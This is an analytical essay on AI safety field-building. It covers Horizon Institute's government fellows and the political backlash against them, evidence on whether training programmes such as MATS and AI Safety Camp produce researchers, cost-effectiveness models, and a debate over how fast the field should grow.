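In 2023 most of the named critics feared that Horizon's fellows would help big AI companies. By autumn 2025 the complaint had changed. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and cost Nvidia business. One fellow had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both got offers to stay in government.

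The Examiner's main example was Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana. His office had hosted a Horizon fellow, and in August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers first access to the best chips. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the act. The timing is therefore the only evidence of the fellow's influence, and a Republican who distrusts China could easily favour export controls without a fellow suggesting them. Horizon repeated that hosts direct the fellows' work. A source close to Horizon said that fellows disagreed about both export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against predictions of an AI apocalypse.

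Industry-funded political groups then began attacking the wider movement too. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) quotes a spokesman for Leading the Future warning of "extreme ideological gatekeepers". The fund, backed by Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, planned to spend up to $125 million on the 2026 elections. Safety advocates had started a rival fund, Public First, to which Anthropic pledged $20 million. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, groups on the industry's side accuse "doomers" of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. Raji had made a similar argument in 2023, for very different reasons.

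Administration officials joined the criticism in September 2026. Forlini reports that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called its ideology "dangerous". The officials attacked the whole movement and gave no evidence about any particular fellow. Their attacks could still hurt fellows, since a Republican office may not want to explain why it has someone whose salary came from an effective altruist's fortune. Richard Ngo's warning that people resist a group that seems to be gathering power fits this reaction well, though the officials also had a policy to defend.

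### Did quiet placement work?

Placement has worked in the narrow sense that people stay in policy work. Horizon says that over 90% of its former fellows have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, and Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* earlier put the figure at 100%. Both figures include jobs at think tanks. Horizon also looks for people who want a career in public service, so some would have entered policy work without it.

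There is less evidence that fellows changed policy. Houed helped write a congressional report on competition in digital markets and later worked on AI strategy at the Commerce Department. The Senate Commerce Committee hired a Horizon fellow who had worked there on policy under the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds American chip-making and research. Another fellow helped run the government's free Covid test programme. These people plainly did useful work in places that needed them, but only their colleagues could say whether any rule came out differently because of them.

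The clearest influence came from someone much more senior, Jason Matheny, who was CSET's founding director, oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and then took over RAND. According to the Examiner, he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week. President Biden signed his executive order on AI that month. Matheny was describing his own organisation's success to its staff, so his account deserves some skepticism, though he was in a position to know.

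President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The revocation is the best argument that quiet placement left the field exposed. Donors had concentrated on elite institutions for about a decade. The officials they persuaded could write an order, but few voters would object when the next president cancelled it. The Inquirer cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, which found that the public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness in AI, told the newspaper that money on both sides had polarised policymakers. Some AI safety groups have since turned to mass campaigning.

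This argument is weaker than it seems. An executive order is easy to revoke no matter who drafts it, and a public campaign in 2020 would have had to explain a danger that few people could yet see. Placement also did not depend on one party. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the institute recruited its largest cohort during Trump's second term. Export controls, the policy most often linked to its fellows, also have Republican supporters. The officials' campaign does not seem to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

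Turnover is a more lasting weakness. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies Congress, points out that most fellows leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them. He would rather Congress hired its own experts. Zwetsloot agrees that fellowships are not a long-term solution. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a new Office of Technology Assessment would cost about $100 million a year. That is a tiny share of the federal budget but more than three times the grants recorded for Horizon over three years. Kosar sees little sign that Congress wants to pay.

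Fellowships will therefore probably keep supplying much of the expertise, if offices still accept fellows. Applications for Horizon's 2027 cohort closed on 30 August 2026, about two weeks before the Pentagon's post. Those fellows will start looking for hosts in April. The number that Republican offices and federal agencies take will be the first good measure of how much damage the attacks have done.

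## How good is the evidence that the programmes worked?

As with Horizon, it is hard to tell which participants in programmes that train AI safety researchers would have entered the field anyway. There is good evidence that many former participants now work in the field and think the programmes helped. The evidence on how much difference the programmes made is much weaker, and most of it comes from asking the participants.

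To judge a programme, a funder needs to know what its participants would have done otherwise, how valuable their later work was, and what it all cost. Leaving aside the value of the work, the calculation is simple:

cost per additional researcher = C / (N × (p₁ − p₀))

A programme's cost per additional researcher is its total cost divided by the number of participants who became researchers because of it. If a fellowship spends $1 million on 50 people and 40 become researchers, it spends $25,000 per researcher. But if 35 would have become researchers anyway, the fellowship added only five, at $200,000 each.

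Programmes usually publish p₁ and say little about p₀. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviews what 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot Impact and Horizon, had made public. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave its full cost per outcome. She estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programmes. She adds that most are small and busy, and that their staff have no training in evaluation.

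### Coefficient Giving's surveys

The largest body of evidence comes from the field's main funder. In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI labs, staff of safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. It asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career paths. In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding.

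| Influence named in 2023 | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

Many respondents named a funded programme when they could have answered "my partner" or "curiosity", as some did, which is some evidence that the programmes influenced them. Bergal concludes that deliberate efforts make a big difference to careers. She also warns that the sample was ad hoc, and that people who knew who was asking may have been more likely to think of programmes that Coefficient Giving funded. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data. The answers mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was just starting,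 so its 2% doesn't show how influential it is now.

A more basic limit is that the survey covered people who had already entered the field or come close to it. It can estimate how many of them passed through a university group, but not how many group members later entered the field. The 82 people who named university groups might have come from groups with 1,000 members in total or 50,000, and the groups would be much more effective in the first case. The survey is therefore better evidence of how influences compare with one another than of how often any of them works.

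### What former participants report

MATS has published more about its former fellows than most programmes have. In early to mid-2024 it surveyed everyone from its first four rounds, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control (the study of how to keep systems safe even if they have bad aims), and another 29% did alignment research independently.

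Together, the two groups make up 78% of the people who replied. The share of all former fellows who worked in alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but it can't be determined from the survey alone.

MATS also asked respondents what the programme had changed. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. The report says that for 78%, a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining the two answers makes the figure hard to interpret, since someone who thinks the publication would very likely have happened anyway can honestly answer "possibly". Ten percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

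When MATS asked former fellows how it had helped in their job applications, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% mentioned a stronger record to show employers. Nearly two-thirds had met a research collaborator. A few reported drawbacks: one said they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another came away feeling out of place in the field.

The survey also found that 30% would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this perhaps its most important result, because people that motivated are the most likely to have gone into alignment research anyway. The concern is fair, but being motivated doesn't give someone an experienced mentor, and 72% of respondents rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value.

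In 2025 MATS surveyed its former fellows again, and 123 replied. Besides the skills and stronger CVs already described, 24 credited professional connections, 21 credited a mentor's reference and 13 credited individual support from staff. According to the written summary of MATS's analysis, connections and credentials dominate and fewer people named skills, but skills rank first in the analysis's table.

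The job figures in the same analysis are also hard to trust. In one round, it lists all ten respondents as working at an AI safety organisation and eight of them as working at a frontier lab. The analysis may have counted labs as safety organisations, included past jobs, or misclassified some answers. MATS itself advises treating the survey results as an upper bound, because engaged and successful people were more likely to reply.

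A smaller follow-up had less encouraging results. Between April and July 2024, 36 fellows stayed on for a four-month extension, which required a mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a good research plan. About five months later, 18 of them answered a survey or gave interviews. MATS found that 61% of respondents worked full-time on AI safety, but 33% were doing independent research and 17%, or three people, had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so.

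Some of the independent researchers were still looking for permanent positions. The 29% doing independent research in the larger survey may therefore include people who wanted a job and couldn't find one. Counting everyone "working on alignment" as a success would include any such people.

Less is known about BlueDot. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, BlueDot's analysis of its 2022 cohort found that 37% worked full-time in AI safety. That would be a high share for a part-time course, but some participants may already have had safety jobs when they enrolled. More recently, BlueDot has claimed that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Thomas-Walters could find no definition of an impactful role, no number of graduates and no method. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the course, wrote in 2024 that people enrol because the topic already interests them, so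 nobody can know which of their later steps the course caused.

### Selection bias and shared credit

A modest programme can look excellent because of who gets in and who answers its surveys. Suppose a fellowship admits 100 strong applicants, 60 of whom would have become safety researchers anyway. With the fellowship's help, 75 do. In a later survey, 60% of the researchers respond but only 20% of the others, giving 45 replies from researchers and 5 from everyone else. The fellowship can truthfully report that 90% of respondents work in AI safety, even though it added only 15 researchers out of the 100 people admitted.

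The second mistake is to count one person several times, as the groups that helped Adam Kaufman could do. If a researcher takes BlueDot's course, then does ARENA, SPAR and MATS, and then gets a job, each programme might estimate that it deserves half the credit. Their reports would then add up to two researchers, though only one person was hired. If each programme spent $20,000 on this person, each would report a cost of $40,000 per researcher, though together they spent $80,000 on one. If the person also had a 60% chance of entering the field without any of them, the four programmes added an expected 0.4 of a researcher, at $200,000 per additional researcher.

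If the researcher in this example would have given up had any one of the four programmes been missing, each programme could correctly claim full credit for them. A funder deciding whether to close one programme can use that claim, because closing it would lose the researcher. But when adding up what the whole pipeline has achieved, a funder must count the researcher only once.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is an example of shared credit. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, says Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS. He also describes his personal research grants as very important, and credits people in the Bay Area who encouraged him and the donors who provided his starting capital. The organisers of AI Safety Camp list two of Apollo's founders and four of its jobs among their alumni's achievements.

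### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which has one of the smallest budgets in Thomas-Walters's audit ($60,000 to $300,000 a year), is the only programme there that has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS doubts that this shows unusual virtue, since the camp had trouble raising money and so had more reason to commission an assessment.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), by Sam Holton and colleagues, surveyed participants and, to get around the bias in survey replies, also traced the careers of 101 people who had attended three online camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had done so since, not counting their camp projects. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or about 8%, who had plausibly changed direction because of the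 camp.

The survey gave a wider range. Of 24 respondents, four (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. But 249 people had attended, and if the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the share falls to 1.6%. Holton settled on 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

For a camp of 100 people, the estimated cost per new researcher was $6,000 to $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed, and was surprised to find several clear cases.

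This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, because the researchers looked for publications. But they still had to guess what the eight would have done otherwise. Someone who signs up for an AI safety camp has probably already started moving towards the field. The method could also have missed people who moved into policy or operations and published nothing. Arb's directors had attended the camp, and both they and the organisers commented on a draft. Arb disclosed this and said that Holton's investigation was independent.

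Arb Research also admitted that it couldn't measure the quality of the new researchers' work. A researcher who costs $12,000 to produce is a bargain only if the research is useful and somebody will pay for it afterwards. Holton and his co-author, Misha Yagudin, note that if money is scarcer than people, producing more researchers won't advance the field.

### Research years per million dollars

The Center for AI Safety tried to put quality, timing and cost into one number. Its 2023 models estimate each programme's output in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year's work today by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at the peak of their career, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of how to stop people fooling a model with specially designed inputs. For one participant, the model calculates

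QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt

over the 60 years after the programme begins. The first two terms describe the person. The value of s depends on the job: a professor counts as ten research scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. Ability, a, is relative to the average researcher. The other terms vary over time: h is the time spent on research, r its relevance, p productivity compared with the person's peak, d the discount for later work, and k the chance of still being in AI. The programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

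The simplest example has ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Each one who did would work on irrelevant topics without the programme and do 58 years of relevant research with it. Ignoring the other adjustments, the benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs. At a cost of $200,000, that is 58 QARYs per million dollars.

The Center for AI Safety applied the full model to real programmes, several of them its own:

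| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Well-funded student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting hidden faults in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
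| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

By comparison, paying an unusually productive scientist to work on hidden faults for a year came to 170 per million dollars.

The social event's score is remarkable, but a funder should not believe it without better data. The event cost only about $15 a head, many of the guests were professors, and the model assumes that each guest's research shifted very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. The Center asked people with experience of such programmes what researchers tended to work on before and after, and used its own judgement of how relevant each topic was, but nobody surveyed the guests. When a reader asked where these estimates came from, a member of the team called the process "far from perfect" and said future versions should survey participants.

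The results also depend heavily on other assumptions. The model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so a year of work done eight years from now counts for about a sixth as much as a year of work today. Adjusting for productivity, people leaving AI and delay cut Atlas's score from 340 to 4.7. A student programme's result could differ a thousandfold between two reasonable opinions about which research is relevant. The framework also doesn't count the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so it can't be used to evaluate a fellowship like Horizon's.

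Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, as an exchange about AI Safety Camp shows. One of the assessment's authors assumed that each new researcher would cost $30,000 and do ten years' worth of work, which gives 333 QARYs per million dollars. After someone objected that this was too optimistic, the author applied the Center's discount and left out the half of the recruits who might become engineers, which lowered the result to about 75. A three-year delay before the recruits started work would halve that figure.

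The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) presents the models as an aid to decisions and their results as tentative. The models are useful for this because a reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it and see what happens. For example, Atlas's high cost per pupil counts against it under most assumptions. But the models mostly convert guesses about a programme's effects into a cost per unit, and they contain very little evidence about whether the guesses are right.

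### Comparing participants with rejected applicants

Thomas-Walters proposes a way to measure programmes' effects without relying on participants' guesses. Most programmes score their applicants and admit those above some cut-off. If the cut-off is 70, an applicant who scores 71 is probably very similar to one who scores 69, but only the first gets in. If people just above the line later do much better than people just below it, the programme is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study early-career grants and start-up accelerators.

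Thomas-Walters would count applicants as successes if they were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Programmes already have the scores, and an evaluator could look up most people's jobs on LinkedIn, so applicants wouldn't have to answer any questions. Programmes would need consent or another legal basis for using old applications this way. To stop a programme from hiding an unwelcome result, she recommends publishing the plan in advance and having someone who doesn't know who was admitted record the outcomes.

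The main practical obstacle is sample size. Suppose half of the applicants just below the admission cutoff end up in AI safety, compared with 65% of those just above it. Even a simple comparison of the two groups would need about 170 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With the 63 people on MATS's summer 2026 waiting list and 63 fellows, a study could reliably detect only a difference of about 24 percentage points or more, and a full regression discontinuity would need still more people. If a study this small found no effect, that would not mean the fellowship had failed. Programmes could pool their data, but they would learn less about each one.

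MATS's selection process also makes the fellowship's effect hard to measure. Its numerical cut-off only decides who may apply to mentors, and applicants just above it almost never got a place, so comparing them with applicants just below would reveal little about the fellowship. The waiting list is a better comparison group, because mentors had ranked everyone on it. But the people mentors ranked higher may have been better candidates, which would explain some of the difference in later careers.

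Some rejected applicants also apply again, and others join Astra or SPAR or start a doctorate. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants in the summer 2026 round had applied before. The comparison would therefore measure how much MATS adds to what people can find elsewhere. That helps a donor choosing between fellowships, but it could seriously understate what the fellowships achieve together.

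Some field-builders object that people near the cut-off are the wrong ones to study. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good wrote that its camps run mainly for the best three participants, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters replies that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. She is probably right that they would get jobs anyway, but it is less clear that they would start as soon or found an organisation without the programme. She accepts that her study design is better at showing whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60 than whether it should exist.

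It is also uncertain how well anyone can identify the best three in advance. She cites a retrospective by the forum writer LawrenceC, in which a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers and rated them again later. Of the two who did best, one had at first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average.

A lottery among good applicants would give clearer results. Kidd resists the idea because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, and because a slightly worse choice could waste a top mentor's time when AI may advance quickly. He also says that MATS aims mainly to get talented people into the field faster, though it also aims to recruit people who would never have joined otherwise. These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants, which would leave every fellow with the mentor who chose them. Such a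 study could also test Kidd's claim about speed by measuring how long each group took to find a first safety job.

Nobody appears to have published such a study of an AI safety programme. The closest example that Thomas-Walters found is a 2024 survey of people at EAGx conferences by Fodor and Tidmarsh, which compared changes among attendees with changes in another group but didn't use the admissions cut-off. Clay collected more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and in January 2024 asked for someone to estimate how many would have entered the field anyway, but Thomas-Walters knows of nobody who has done so. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS but has not published them. Thomas-Walters's audit prompted ML4Good to publish its own assessment, including costs and a response rate, and ML4Good plans to compare its next cohort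 with rejected applicants.

Even a perfect comparison would not show whom the employer would otherwise have hired. If a former fellow gets a job that an equally good candidate would have taken, the fellowship has changed one person's career without adding anyone to the field, though it may have saved the employer time by identifying a strong candidate. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they fill a post, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if their first choice had never applied. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on this. The answers would matter most for junior research posts, which often attract dozens of qualified people.

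## How fast should the field grow?

A programme that adds researchers could still harm the field by adding them too quickly. People in any field know a lot that nobody has written down, such as which ideas have failed and how a promising result can mislead. In AI safety, they also know the arguments about why advanced AI might be dangerous and what kind of research would help. Newcomers learn much of this from colleagues and have to absorb it before they can teach others. If too many arrive at once, beginners learn from other beginners, and the average level of skill, understanding or motivation falls. Critics of fast growth call this dilution.

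In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), one reader compared the danger of growing too fast to "Eternal September". In the early years of online discussion groups, new students arrived every September and took a few weeks to learn the customs. From about 1993, providers such as AOL let in the general public, and newcomers kept coming all year. Many regulars felt the groups never recovered. The reader thought a field can also pass on its knowledge as long as it grows below a certain rate.

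### How many newcomers can a field teach?

Suppose a field grows by a fraction g each year and nobody leaves. For each person who was there a year ago there are now 1 + g people, so the share who joined in the last year is

g / (1 + g)

and the share who joined in the last T years is 1 − 1/(1 + g)ᵀ. If people need three years before they can teach others, the burden on the experienced rises steeply with the growth rate:

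| Yearly growth | Joined in the last year | Joined in the last three years | Newcomers per experienced person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 25% | 0.3 |
| 25% | 20% | 49% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 33% | 70% | 2.4 |
| 100% | 50% | 88% | 7.0 |

Departures add to the burden, because newcomers also have to replace the people who leave. If the field grows by a fraction g in a year and a fraction d of last year's members leave, the share of first-year people is (g + d)/(1 + g). With 25% growth and 10% leaving, that share is 28%, compared with 20% if nobody left.

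McAleese's totals imply that the technical side of AI safety grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025, which is close to the second row. One newcomer for each experienced person may be harder to manage than it sounds, because many experienced people don't mentor anyone, and staff counts leave out most people in research fellowships, who probably outnumber the technical staff. If dilution is happening, it should show up in the fellowships before it shows up in the established research groups.

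### When is a lower average worth it?

A fall in average quality doesn't necessarily make a field worse off. If 100 researchers each produce 10 units of useful work a year, their total is 1,000. If 50 newcomers join and produce 4 units each, the average drops to 8, but the total rises to 1,200.

The newcomers also take up other people's time. If each one costs the rest of the field 3 units, the total is 1,050, still an improvement. If each one costs 5 units, the total is 950, and the field would have done better without them. In general, n newcomers change the total by

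n × (q − c)

where q is what each newcomer produces and c is what everyone else loses. The field gains whenever q is larger than c, even if q is far below the old average. The case against fast growth therefore has to show that c is large, or that some newcomers do harm.

The reader who mentioned Eternal September gave several reasons to think c is large. Selection takes time from highly skilled people, and good applications are easier to miss in a large pile. Talented beginners also need capable people around them, so a local group that fills up with weaker members may hold back the people a fellowship would want later. The reader also suspected that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value, and that a high concentration of talent attracts them more than a large field does.

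Some evidence suggests that a scientific field's size can itself slow its progress. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes very many papers a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, and new work is less likely to become widely cited or to change the field's direction. They argue that researchers facing so many papers have too little time to consider unfamiliar ideas, so they rely on work that everyone already knows.

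Growth would cause this problem even if every paper were good, so no selection committee can prevent it. However, citations are an imperfect measure of progress, and the largest subjects in the study publish tens of thousands of papers a year. AI safety is far smaller and can probably grow a lot before it has this problem to the same degree, although its researchers may already focus too much on a few popular topics.

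### The argument since 2022

Ryan Kidd of MATS traces the field's caution about growth to an influential 2022 memo. Its author, whom Kidd does not name, opposed "mass movement building" in AI safety, arguing that it would lower the field's quality. By the following spring, Kidd was answering related objections that programmes trained more people than there were jobs, that some of those people would end up advancing AI, and that newcomers would simply adopt their mentors' opinions.

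On jobs, Kidd (2023) pointed out in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that some former fellows create positions for others. Three had already started teams or organisations, including Apollo Research. He also expected more employers and funders to appear as interest in AI grew. He counted a return to academia or industry as a success if the person did more alignment work there or gained skills for a later alignment job. Counting these returns as successes makes the complaint about jobs hard to test, because a fellow who goes back to a doctorate may be building useful skills or may have failed to find work, and the two look the same in the statistics.

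Kidd described how MATS tried to make fellows think for themselves rather than defer to their mentors. A month into the programme, each fellow had to submit a plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how it would help. MATS invited speakers who disagreed with one another and mixed fellows from different mentors' groups in housing and discussions. It told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how their mentors saw the problem without taking it on trust. These measures show what MATS intended more than what its fellows learned, but several fellows had switched mentors when their interests changed, which is modest evidence that they did not feel bound to one person's views.

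A few days later Kidd circulated a memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023), that accepted part of the case against growth. He argued that research organisations should stay small, because one that outgrows its capacity to manage research dilutes its vision. Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire enough research managers. He proposed having more organisations work side by side. The shortage was therefore of "research leads", who can choose a problem, explain why it matters and direct others. MIRI had hired almost nobody for a long time, but hired five people as soon as one such lead joined. Engineers and other contributors were easier to train, and Kidd thought they did not need to share the field's aims as closely as leads did.

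Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, argued in the same year that the field was far too small. He compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, and wrote that about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees worked on aligning systems more capable than people. The first comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since most machine learning researchers do nothing to bring dangerous AI closer. Aschenbrenner was at least as unhappy with the quality of the work. He thought barely anyone was attacking the central problem, and he wanted the best machine learning researchers to join a large, well-funded effort. Someone who worries that growth will dilute the field could agree with nearly all of this, because Aschenbrenner wanted excellent researchers and not simply more people.

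In 2023 Kidd called the concerns about growth "real and important", but by 2025 he had become less patient with them. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he wrote that he didn't really understand the worry about dilution. If outreach brings in many weak candidates, he argued, grantmakers and fellowships can keep their standards high, forums can moderate more strictly, and funders can cut grants as a last resort. He added that most capable people were still outside the field, so growth might not lower average ability at all. Even if it did, he expected the total effect to be larger. He acknowledged that he was arguing for the importance of his own kind of work and had less evidence than he would have liked.

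Kidd relies mainly on yearly growth rates. Applications from would-be mentors at MATS were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications from would-be fellows by a factor of 1.8, while the number of working researchers was growing by a factor of only 1.25. At those rates, the number of fellowship applicants per working researcher triples in three years. Kidd concludes that a shortage of training programmes and founders is holding the field back.

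The same figures fit the opposite conclusion, that the field is growing about as fast as it can absorb people. The number of applications is also a poor measure of available talent, because a programme receives more as it becomes better known, and the same person may apply to several programmes or reapply to one.

Kidd hoped the field would grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. A tenfold increase requires growth of 33% a year, not much faster than today, and would mean that 58% of people in the field had joined within the last three years. A hundredfold increase requires 78% a year and would raise that share to 82%, or more than four newcomers for each experienced person. The field could probably reach the lower target with mentoring much like today's, but it could reach the higher one only if people learned to teach others in far less than three years.

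Kidd also observed that frontier AI companies had doubled or tripled in size each year, apparently without worrying about dilution. But a company soon finds out whether its product sells. Another reader of the essay noted that safety non-profits get their feedback mainly from funders, the labs and what is prestigious in the Bay Area, and all three can reward the wrong work for years.

### Have MATS fellows got better or worse?

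Oliver Habryka of Lightcone turned the general argument into a dispute about MATS when he replied to the essay. He denied that a programme can just filter out the people it doesn't want. He argued that many of those it rejects already consider themselves part of the field and believe they deserve its money and jobs. Some will learn to look like what the selectors want, which makes references, test scores and applications less informative. He compared this with the pressure on elite universities to lower their admission standards and inflate grades.

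Kidd answered that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants and that MATS had raised its standard in every round for four years. The first point doesn't fully answer the objection, since an applicant who has learned to imitate a good candidate has no need to complain. Still, Habryka's argument rests mostly on analogy. A reader who favoured growth pointed out that investment banks and trading firms also attract many people who try to game their selection, and still cope. The reader conceded that the task is harder in AI safety, because it takes much longer to learn whether someone's work was good.

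Kidd's claim about rising standards astonished Habryka. He thought it was obvious that the median participant had been getting worse for several rounds. By the end of the programme, he said, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Recent participants might be better machine learning researchers than the early ones, but he considered them worse contributors to the field.

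Kidd disputed the claim about half the fellows and gave numbers for the improvement. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). Its acceptance rate for would-be mentors had fallen from 100% to 27%. Mentors' ratings, scores on a coding test and job placements had all risen.

The acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality, because it depends on who applies. If a programme takes 33 of 100 applicants and then attracts 667 more who have no chance, its acceptance rate falls to 4.3%, though it admits the same people. Habryka added that his theory predicts a falling rate, since more applicants means more people trying to game the process.

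The other measures don't settle much either. Coding scores barely correlate with mentors' ratings, and the ratings hardly changed over the four rounds before summer 2026, although they may have risen earlier. Habryka suspected that any rise came from a change in the mentors. If more of them want someone who can run experiments well, and MATS finds such people, the ratings will go up whether or not the fellows understand the wider problem. He wanted to see each mentor's ratings over time. Kidd called Habryka's account of the mentors "basically correct" but considered the change a good one.

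Kidd's numbers measure skill in carrying out research, while Habryka's complaint is about knowing which research matters and caring why. Both could be right about the trend. MATS has moved from theoretical work towards experiments, and Kidd said it had often offered workshops and reading groups on strategy, which drew less interest than its seminars.

A participant who attended both the fourth and eighth rounds guessed that quality had gone down slightly. In their view, the fourth round had more people who were very impressive, but also more who were very incompetent. In the eighth, some fellows seemed never to have thought seriously about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it, and a significant minority had preordered Yudkowsky's new book on the subject. The participant also remembered that fellows had to take an introductory safety course before the fourth round, but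 not before the eighth.

One person's memory of two rounds is weak evidence, but it suggests that a stricter selection process may exclude some unusual people who would have done exceptionally well, along with the weakest applicants. If a few researchers account for most of the progress, this could leave the field worse off even as the average fellow improved.

Another reader offered an explanation that doesn't assume that standards fell. The first rounds of MATS could recruit people who had been interested in AI safety for years but had never had such a programme to apply to. Once they had taken part, MATS had to recruit people who were newer to the subject. A field that grows quickly will run out of such long-interested people sooner, and will then have to teach newcomers what its early recruits already knew.

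One mentor in the programme worried more about how deeply fellows thought than about whether they feared extinction. Most projects at the most recent poster session had struck the mentor as shallow. Fellows have about three months and need something to show employers, so they choose projects that are sure to produce a result. For the next round, the mentor selected people who would be happy to think without that pressure. Even good fellows have an incentive to choose safe projects, and faster growth would strengthen it if more fellows competed for each job.

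MATS could test Habryka's claim about half the fellows with little effort. The participant who attended two rounds suggested giving applicants some basic questions to answer without internet access, such as why a system trained by reward might start to seek power. MATS could ask the same questions at the end of each round and have outsiders mark the answers without knowing which round they came from. This would provide evidence rather than impressions about future rounds, though it would not show what the fellows of 2022 knew. Kidd proposed following the careers of people from several programmes to learn whether larger ones produce weaker researchers. He expected participants in SPAR, which took about three times as many people as MATS, to have less impact on average.

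### Where faster growth would do the least damage

Opponents and defenders of growth often misunderstand each other because they don't specify what should grow. In *Please help me sense-check my assumptions*, one field-builder hoped to ask critics such as Habryka which activities they supported and which they opposed. Some activities need much more of senior researchers' time than others. An online course for a thousand beginners takes little of it, while a hundred extra fellows take a great deal. Advertising a fellowship to more people mainly adds to the work of selecting fellows.

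Recruiting experienced people also strains the field less than recruiting students, because experienced recruits mainly need to learn the arguments about AI risk. In 2023 only about 10% of MATS fellows were postdoctoral researchers, and MATS wanted more.

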